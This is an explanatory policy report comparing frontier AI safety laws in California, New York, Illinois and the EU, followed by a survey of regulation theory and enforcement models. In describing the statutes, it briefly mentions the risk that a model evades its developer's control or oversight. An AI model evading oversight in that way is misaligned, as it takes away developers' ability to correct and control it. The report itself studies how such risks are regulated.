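# Enforcing the safety procedures that frontier AI developers write for themselves

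## What the duties are and which laws impose them

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois passed laws on how the few companies that train the most powerful AI models must manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe. The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has yearly revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models, and must then comply with it. The EU's AI Act places related duties on a wider group of companies.

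Each company largely decides how safe its models must be, because none of these laws sets a required level of safety. The state can penalise a company for departing from what it decided. The public's protection therefore depends on what the company chose to write and on whether anyone with the power to act can find out that the company has not followed it.

### Rules on results, technology and management

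Management-based regulation requires firms to make and follow their own plans for controlling a risk. A legislature that wants safe milk, for example, could require a dairy to work out where contamination could enter its process, decide what to do at each of those points, write the decisions down in a food safety plan, keep records and correct what goes wrong. It could instead regulate the result, by forbidding the dairy to sell milk with more than a set number of bacteria in it, or the technology, by ordering the dairy to heat the milk to 72 degrees Celsius for 15 seconds.

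The same choice arises for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A rule on results would forbid companies from releasing a model that gives an untrained person real help with such a weapon. A rule on technology would require every company to install a specified filter on questions about dangerous pathogens. Under a rule on management, the company itself decides how much help counts as dangerous, tests its model against that threshold, chooses safeguards and documents what it did. This duty is procedural, meaning the company must plan, assess, document and report in a certain way but need not reach a given safety result.

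The case for management rules in frontier AI rests largely on the companies' knowledge. They employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and they see the test results first. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), adds a problem of timing that it calls an evidence dilemma. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks, which legislators can use when they write the next law.

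Results are also harder to measure in AI than in food safety, where an inspector can count bacteria in a sample. The state laws on AI concern events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and nobody can test for those by waiting for them to happen. Developers instead use proxies, such as question sets on virology or simulated break-ins to computer networks, but experts disagree about how well scores on these tests predict real harm. A court could not apply a rule on results until there was an agreed measure.

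An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, came closer to regulating the technology itself. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began to train it. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

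The companies that write these plans know the most about the risk, but they also bear the cost of reducing it, so they have a reason to write an undemanding plan. Food law in the United States deals with this partly by requiring that the controls in a plan significantly minimise or prevent the hazard, and an inspector can object to a plan that would not. The state AI laws have no equivalent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Because developers need only explain "whether" and how they do these things, a framework can cover a required topic with a weak answer.

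### From voluntary frameworks to statute

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. After the veto of SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, then carried a narrower bill meant to enact the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently. New York's legislature later adopted almost the same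 finding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the wider process as a coevolution between governments and companies, with disagreement remaining on definitions and scope.

Legislators based the statute on a practice that companies had designed for themselves. They made it compulsory for the largest companies and added a penalty for violations, without first asking an agency to work out what a good framework contains.

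The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design and carry out risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. SB 53 fits the "trust" half of this description better than the "verify" half. The act gives the state confidential summaries, incident reports and protected channels for employees, but it does not itself empower the state to enter a developer's premises, test a model or demand the evidence behind a published summary. To verify companies' claims, California will have to rely on those sources, on powers its officials hold under other laws, or on what outsiders notice in the published documents.

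### How SB 53 works, step by step

The mechanism applies to "catastrophic risk", narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes losses in share value and harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. Fraud spread over many small incidents and slow damage to public health also fall outside the law, however large the total harm.

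A large frontier developer must first write a framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe which capability thresholds the company uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which mitigations it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the company uses outside evaluators, how it secures the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model), how it responds to incidents, and which internal governance practices sustain the process. The company must explain how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, and when it revises the framework. Finally, the framework must address risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

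A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. Under the statute's plain wording, a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could meet this requirement by saying so.

The company must then publish the framework on its website. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must review the framework at least once a year. It can make material changes without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

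SB 53 requires the developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. The duty to comply separates SB 53 from an ordinary disclosure law.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information.

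Other reports go to the state and stay confidential. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, the statute's term for a defined set of serious events, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition leaves out some events that many people would call serious. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office may review these reports but does not have to.

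The statute also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also forbidden from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Unlike the reporting duties, this rule is not limited to the documents the statute requires, so it could cover an executive's claim in an interview.

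California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large frontier developer liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring the civil action needed to recover it. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty equals 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The act does not define how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test and then sells the model for 100 days, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or many, and the maximum penalty could rise from $1 million to $100 million.

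The civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must publish transparency reports, report incidents and make no false statements, yet the act sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so. New York and Illinois wrote their main penalty clauses the same way. A developer counts as large based on its revenue in the preceding year, so a well-funded new company could train one of the world's most capable models before the framework duty or the penalty applied to it.

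SB 53 exposes developers to more legal risk when they make stricter promises, which gives them a reason to write their frameworks in general terms. Suppose a large developer has written that it will not release a model above a certain biological threshold until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. If it releases such a model with the testing half done, it has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can sue without showing that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous. A competitor that never made this promise could release an equally capable model with no outside testing and not break its own framework.

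### What legislators took out of SB 53

An earlier version of the bill dealt with some of these weaknesses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had passed it by ten votes to none, and the later amendments, in the committee's account, were meant to address opponents' concerns. Among other things, they:

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
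- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, leaving employees only;
- moved risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure to confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services;
- raised the revenue line for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm;
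- added the good-faith exemption to the ban on false statements.

Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

Most of these cuts reduce what people outside the company can learn, and the lower maximum reduces what a breach costs. An auditor would have read documents that the public cannot see. Contractors often do testing work that employees do not, and they lost the act's protection for reporting what they find. The framework, which the large companies already had, survived almost intact. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce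 and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

### New York's RAISE Act as amended

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The last duty concerned results, so a company could have violated it even while fully following its own framework.

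The amended act contains no such duty. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with a text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026), and the duties start on 1 January 2027.

New York's law is stricter than California's in several ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them, so New York has a better argument against a vague framework. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large frontier developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three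 months, whereas in California it only has to specify a reasonable schedule. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. However, New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

The largest difference is that New York is setting up an office that can make rules to implement its act, while California gave no agency a comparable general power. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and large frontier developers will pay for it in proportionate shares. It may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including requirements that developers provide information after an incident and send their frameworks to the office. If the office finds that published frameworks are too vague to check, it can try to address that by regulation, whereas California's officials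 would need new legislation. The extent of the office's power to add requirements is debatable, because it covers information and does not obviously extend to the content of the safeguards.

A large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file that lists its owners, addresses and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The requirement resembles a licence, but a company can meet it without showing anything about safety.

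### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It uses the same definitions and ten topics. It adopts New York's 72-hour limit, penalty amounts and disclosure statement, and adds whistleblower protections modelled on California's. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

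Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor sees unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and failing to have the audit done is itself a violation. California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement.

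*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties begin, and that the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The act sets the later date only for the framework and the audit, so incident reporting and the ban on false statements also appear to start in 2027.

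California, New York and Illinois all let a developer satisfy some duties by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. The Illinois clause refers to complying with "this Act", which is broader and could matter a great deal if Congress legislates. However, Illinois can designate a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

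The law firm concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since a company that offers its models nationwide will have to comply with all three states' laws. This is plausible for the framework, which a company can write once. It is less plausible for the other duties, because the company will answer to three attorneys general and report to different agencies, and only one state's auditors will check its compliance.

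### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly what the state laws call foundation models. It applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Models "with systemic risk" carry further duties, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this class. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the act has no revenue test.

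For a model in this class, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes these general duties in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, while others must do so in another way. Meta declined to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

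Under that chapter, a signatory writes a framework much like the American ones but discloses it mainly to the regulator. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it, and also sends the office a report on each model. It publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In the American states, the public gets the redacted framework, and state officials have no routine right to a fuller copy. The EU arrangement therefore gives more information to the body that can impose a fine and less to researchers and journalists who might notice a discrepancy.

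The Commission also has powers that the state laws do not provide. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, while a single penalty in California cannot exceed $1 million. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the power to fine since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

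The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists eleven changes, none of which alters the computing threshold, the duties of model providers or the 3 per cent fine. The guide also states that the new Articles 75a to 75d let the AI Office fine model providers, but this seems to confuse powers over AI systems with powers over models. According to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new powers concern AI systems, including those that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. The Commission's exclusive authority over models comes from Article 88, which was already in the act.

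| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
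| Main duties | Write, publish and follow a framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements | As California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement every two years | As New York, with a yearly disclosure statement, a yearly audit and whistleblower protections | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model; the Code of Practice adds a framework |
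| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcing body | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and makes rules | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
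| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly independent audit | None; the Code asks for independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Private right to sue | None for breaches of the framework; covered employees can sue over retaliation | None | None under the act | None under the act |

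In the three states, as the last row shows, a person who finds that a company has breached its published framework cannot sue the company under these acts. They can report the breach to an attorney general and wait for that office to act.

### Duties that do more than regulate procedure

Some parts of these laws are substantive. The clearest example in the American statutes is the ban on false statements. A company breaks it by misleading people, whatever procedures it followed. A prosecutor can prove a breach by comparing a statement with internal records, without having to establish how dangerous the model was. The ban on retaliating against covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, works similarly.

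A framework's wording can also create specific duties. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a given threshold without a given safeguard, state law makes that commitment binding for as long as it stays in the document. A vague commitment such as "we will take appropriate measures" is much harder for the Attorney General to enforce.

The EU's rules go further. They require companies to "assess and mitigate" risk, which means reducing it as well as documenting it, and the Commission can judge for itself whether a company's cybersecurity is "adequate". Signatories of the Code must set criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. Each company still sets its own criteria initially, but the AI Office can see them in full, and the company has to defend them to an authority that can take the model off the market.

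Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should include a duty like the one New York dropped, because it would give recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. The group would also let agencies start a formal process for setting standards, including minimum safety measures, and require companies to meet them. The duty would be hard to enforce because a prosecutor would have to prove that a risk was unreasonable, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The same difficulty led legislators to choose management rules. Courts do decide such questions in negligence cases, usually with the help of industry custom and expert witnesses. California's SB 53 creates no duty to take due care. The legislature left the matter to the companies, writing in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

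## Reflexive law and responsive regulation: when regulating procedures is expected to work

Since the early 1980s, scholars of regulation have argued about whether procedural duties like those in the AI laws change what a company does. Reflexive law theory explains why a state might regulate a company's procedures. Responsive regulation theory, which grew partly out of fieldwork in coal mines and nursing homes, explains what backing those procedures need before companies take them seriously.

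### Why regulate procedures at all

In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner described three kinds of law, which treat contracts differently. Under formal law, a court checks that the parties really agreed and then enforces whatever they agreed to. Under substantive law, legislators and judges set or change the terms to get a particular outcome. Under reflexive law, the state tries to even out the parties' bargaining power and makes them take account of outsiders whom the deal affects, but leaves the terms to the parties. In collective bargaining, for example, labour law sets out who may negotiate and by what procedure, and the employer and the union decide the wage.

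Teubner doubted that substantive law could keep working, and he drew on two German social theorists to argue this. Niklas Luhmann held that modern society has split into specialised systems, such as the economy, science, politics and law, each with its own way of reasoning and each too complex for the others to steer. Jürgen Habermas held that officials cannot build a model of social and economic life rich enough to manage it by command. If they are right, a detailed command tends to fail in one of two ways. People in the regulated field carry on much as before, or they obey and the command destroys something valuable in how the field worked. Teubner's examples were schools and welfare services. In frontier AI, a rule listing the dangerous questions that a chatbot must refuse would have done little to regulate later models that work alone for hours or days.

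He wanted legislators to regulate who takes part in a decision, by what procedure and with which rights, rather than the outcome. The role of law, he wrote, is to "decide about decisions, regulate regulations". For a company, this means an internal structure that makes managers notice the harm their decisions do outside the firm. He thought such an "organizational conscience" could work if the law effectively forced the organisation to bring outside conflicts into its own decision-making. A safety framework fits this description closely because it makes a developer consider harm to people outside the company before it releases a model.

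A procedure gives managers an occasion to reflect, but no reason to act on what they find. Teubner thought that institutions reflect only where their members can argue about decisions, so he was assuming a company where objections reach the decision-makers and can change the result. He conceded that the strategy fails where inequalities of power and information persist despite attempts to correct them. He also presented his whole thesis as a hypothesis that still had to withstand empirical testing.

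Erhard Blankenburg objected in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that new procedures had not replaced detailed rules in practice and had repeatedly led to more of them. The state AI laws support this objection to some extent, since they include ten compulsory topics, deadlines measured in hours and defined categories of incident. But Blankenburg was mainly criticizing the claim that law was evolving in a reflexive direction. In his reply, *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Teubner wrote that he would use the underlying theory of self-referring systems as a "strictly heuristic device". A legislature could follow Teubner's advice about procedures whether or not law in general was evolving that way.

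### Who wins the argument inside the company

A more serious objection is that a procedure does not shift power inside a firm. Suppose a law requires only that a developer assess each model before release. The safety team reports that a new model may give real help with biological weapons, but the head of product wants to release it next week because a competitor is about to release its own. The chief executive hears both and sides with the head of product, and the report is filed. The company has complied with the law but made the same decision it would have made without it. It may even be better off, since a thick file makes the decision look careful. Teubner left himself open to this objection when he wrote that the main goal was "neither power-equalization nor an increase of individual participation".

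A procedure can change the balance of power inside a company if someone outside the company enforces it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which draws on years of interviews with executives and observation of inspections, gives several examples. A nursing home administrator told the researchers that without the inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor". Safety directors at coal mines and directors of nursing took inspectors aside to describe hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix, and showed them the files that documented the refusal. They had lost the argument inside the company and expected to win it once an inspector insisted. A chief executive would likewise take an AI safety team's report more seriously if they expected an official to read it.

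These are field observations, so they do not show how often such alliances form, and each alliance depended on a visit from an inspector. Cynthia Estlund, a labour law scholar, reaches a related conclusion about workers and would give them a formal part in self-regulation.

### Rules that the company writes and the state enforces

A decade before that book, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that the state enforce rules that companies write for themselves. Each company writes rules to suit its own circumstances, and a government agency decides whether to ratify them. Breaking a ratified rule is an offence. The company does most of the daily policing through a compliance group, which it must set up to monitor whether people follow the rules and recommend discipline when they do not. If management ignores the group, the head of compliance has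 a legal duty to tell the agency so that the state can step in.

This design gives outsiders and junior insiders some power. The agency can refuse to ratify a rule so weak that nobody could break it. If the chief executive would rather let a matter drop, the head of compliance can answer that staying silent would break the law. Braithwaite found partial versions of the model already in use in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals, so he denied that it was a radical departure.

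The American AI statutes adopt only part of this design. They do not require an official to approve a developer's framework, or a compliance officer to report a breach that management tolerates. To approve frameworks, an agency would need to know enough about frontier models to tell a weak rule from a strong one.

### The enforcement pyramid

In their joint book, Ayres and Braithwaite made enforced self-regulation one part of a wider theory of how regulators should behave. A responsive regulator begins with persuasion, turns to punishment when a firm takes advantage, and returns to persuasion when the firm reforms. They drew these responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base because most cases should end there.

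At the base of the enforcement pyramid, an inspector explains the problem and asks the firm to correct it. This takes few resources, whereas a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. If the firm does nothing, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine. The next step is criminal prosecution, which brings public disgrace as well as a penalty. Executives who had been through such publicity cared deeply about it even when it had done little harm to profits. If prosecution fails too, the agency temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence. At the top, it revokes the licence permanently. Unlike a fine, closing a plant or withdrawing a licence stops the harm even when the managers are too stubborn to respond to incentives.

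A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation and rises to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed government rules with punishment at officials' discretion, and finally to detailed rules with automatic punishment. Companies that want to avoid the next step have a reason to make the current one work, and their trade association has a reason to discipline members whose conduct might lead to stricter regulation.

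A sanction that the agency hardly ever uses can still affect a conversation at the base of the enforcement pyramid, partly because it discourages delay. Compliance usually comes out of negotiation, and a firm that loses nothing by waiting does better to hold out for a more lenient settlement. If each refusal leads to a more severe response, the firm does best to agree at the start. The inspector does not need to mention that the firm could lose its licence, because the firm's lawyers know that.

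Whether regulating procedures works also depends on the motives of the people being regulated. Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing homes that agreed to expensive improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, because the managers thought the improvements were right or simply because the law required them. Inspectors who treat such managers as cheats insult them and provoke them to resist. A regulator with a severe sanction in reserve can safely treat them as honest. Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience with price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 per cent would probably obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible.

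A severe sanction is of little use by itself. Some agencies could only revoke a licence, and this threat had little credibility because taking a television station off the air was politically impossible except for extraordinary offences. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator something it can use for ordinary offences. They also make the most severe sanction credible, because the regulator can escalate to it in steps that each look fair. The US workplace safety agency had the opposite problem. According to the book, it constantly imposed tiny fines with no severe sanction behind them, and so lost firms' cooperation without deterring them.

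The book's evidence for the pyramid is thin. Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite's 1986 study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. But they could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never punishes anyone may be very persuasive, or it may serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors suggests that firms respond to the sanction they imagine, since the actual fines were tiny but the inspectors hinted at something worse. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last in a more litigious country. It would probably not fool a large frontier developer for long either, because the developer's lawyers can look up the maximum penalty.

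### The regulator and the firm as a repeated game

The political scientist John Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, put similar reasoning into numbers, starting from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another, a company fought the agency over a similar rule, delayed its own modernisation for years and then installed the smallest legal scrubber. Scholz estimated the payoffs in these cases and added two hypothetical ones in which one side takes advantage of the other. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the pollution the agency removes.

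| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm should evade, because this saves it $1 million whatever the agency does. The agency should be strict, because this removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does. They end up in the bottom right-hand cell, where both do worse than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

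A firm and its regulator usually meet again, however, so the regulator can play tit-for-tat. It is flexible in the first year, and then strict whenever the firm evaded the year before. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, this simple rule consistently did better than strategies game theorists submitted.

Whether tit-for-tat makes compliance worthwhile depends on how heavily the firm weighs future costs. Let *w* be the discount factor, which is the value the firm puts today on a dollar it will pay next year, multiplied by the chance that there will be another round. In millions of dollars, a firm that always complies pays a total of 2/(1 − *w*). A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each year after that, for a total of 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Complying is cheaper if *w* is above 0.5. Scholz put *w* for an average industrial company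 at about 0.8, and at that value complying costs $10 million and evading costs $13 million. For a company that is nearly out of cash, *w* might be 0.3. Complying then costs $2.9 million and evading costs $2.3 million, so the company evades.

A quicker calculation gives the same threshold. Evading once saves the firm $1 million now but adds $2 million to next year's costs, because the agency will then be strict. The firm therefore complies if 2*w* is greater than 1.

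Scholz assumed that the agency knows by the end of each year what the firm has done. If the agency instead detects only a fraction *q* of evasions, the firm complies only if 2*qw* is greater than 1. With *w* at 0.8, the agency has to catch more than 62.5 per cent of evasions. If it catches none, an evading firm pays $1 million every year while an honest competitor pays $2 million, so evasion is cheaper however much the firm cares about the future.

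A weak sanction has much the same effect. Suppose strict enforcement costs an evading firm $1.5 million a year instead of $3 million. Even if the agency catches every evasion, evading for ever then costs the firm $7 million at the same discount factor, against $10 million for complying. Complying is cheaper only if strict enforcement costs the firm more than $2.25 million a year. A heavier sanction can make up for poor detection, but it must be much heavier. An agency that catches one evasion in ten must add more than $12.5 million to the firm's costs each time it catches one.

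Tit-for-tat also lets every cheat evade the rules once before the agency becomes strict. In the pollution example, the agency loses 50 tons for one year, which it can bear. But if a developer's first evasion is to release a model that helps someone kill thousands of people, strict enforcement the following year does little to remedy the harm.

The firm also takes a risk by cooperating. Once the firm has paid for a better method, the agency can insist on the scrubber as well and get the 125 tons. The California company and its regulator both worried about being exploited, so the company reported its progress in formal letters and the agency would discuss the letters only unofficially, by telephone. A developer takes a similar risk when it tells officials about a worrying test result, and it will tell them less if it expects them to punish it for being candid.

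### Tripartism and capture

Repeated dealings between the same people make cooperation possible, but they also make it easier for the firm to capture the regulator, so that officials come to serve the firm's interests. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that Australian agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. These conditions also favour capture, and they describe frontier AI fairly well, since a few large developers hold much of the expertise. The usual precautions against capture are to rotate officials and limit their discretion, which removes the familiarity and flexibility that cooperation needs.

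Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism instead. A third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, gets all the regulator's information, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. In workplace safety, this means that an elected safety representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and gets a copy of the report. If the inspector does not act on a serious breach, the representative can bring the case. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws broadly along these lines. A third party with only some of these rights is much weaker, because the firm can ignore it if it cannot sue, and it has to guess when to sue if it cannot see the documents.

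The third party counters capture mainly by making it more expensive. In the table above, an evading firm pays $2 million a year less if the agency looks away than if the agency is strict, so it would spend up to that amount on lobbying, friendships or bribes. Suppose that winning over any one body costs $0.5 million a year. Capturing the agency alone would then leave the firm $1.5 million ahead. If three outside groups can also prosecute, the firm has to win over all four bodies, which costs $2 million and uses up the entire gain. If the leaders of even one group can't be won over, the money spent on the others is wasted, because that group can still prosecute.

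In this analysis, some capture is beneficial, and it is called efficient capture. A regulator that considers a firm's costs will not demand a pointless scrubber from a company that has already found a better method, so the company can cooperate safely. Capture is harmful when the regulator stays lenient towards a firm that is evading the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore judge a regulator by how it treats firms that evade the rules rather than by how friendly it is to firms in general.

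They also make a general argument for countervailing power. The firms that pay for a rule are few and organised, while the people it protects are many and scattered, so in most negotiations only the firms are well represented. Suppose a law requires a safety level of 100, the regulator asks for 100 and the firm asks for 60. If they split the difference, the result is 80, which is 20 short of the law. A third party with equal weight that asks for 140 brings the average back to 100. The result would be further from the law than 80 only if the third party asked for more than 200.

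This argument assumes that the law sets a standard and that the third party can bring the result back to it. Under the state AI laws, the only such standard is the one in the developer's own framework. A union or public interest group that gains its rights after the company has written the framework can defend that standard but cannot raise it.

The third party may fail because its leaders accept favours from the firm or use their position to help a political party. The proposed safeguard is competition. Members must be able to see what their representatives have agreed to, and rivals must be able to replace them. This can work even if few members pay attention. One of the book's authors had led Australia's federation of consumer organisations, where few people read the representatives' reports, but enough did that representatives occasionally lost their posts.

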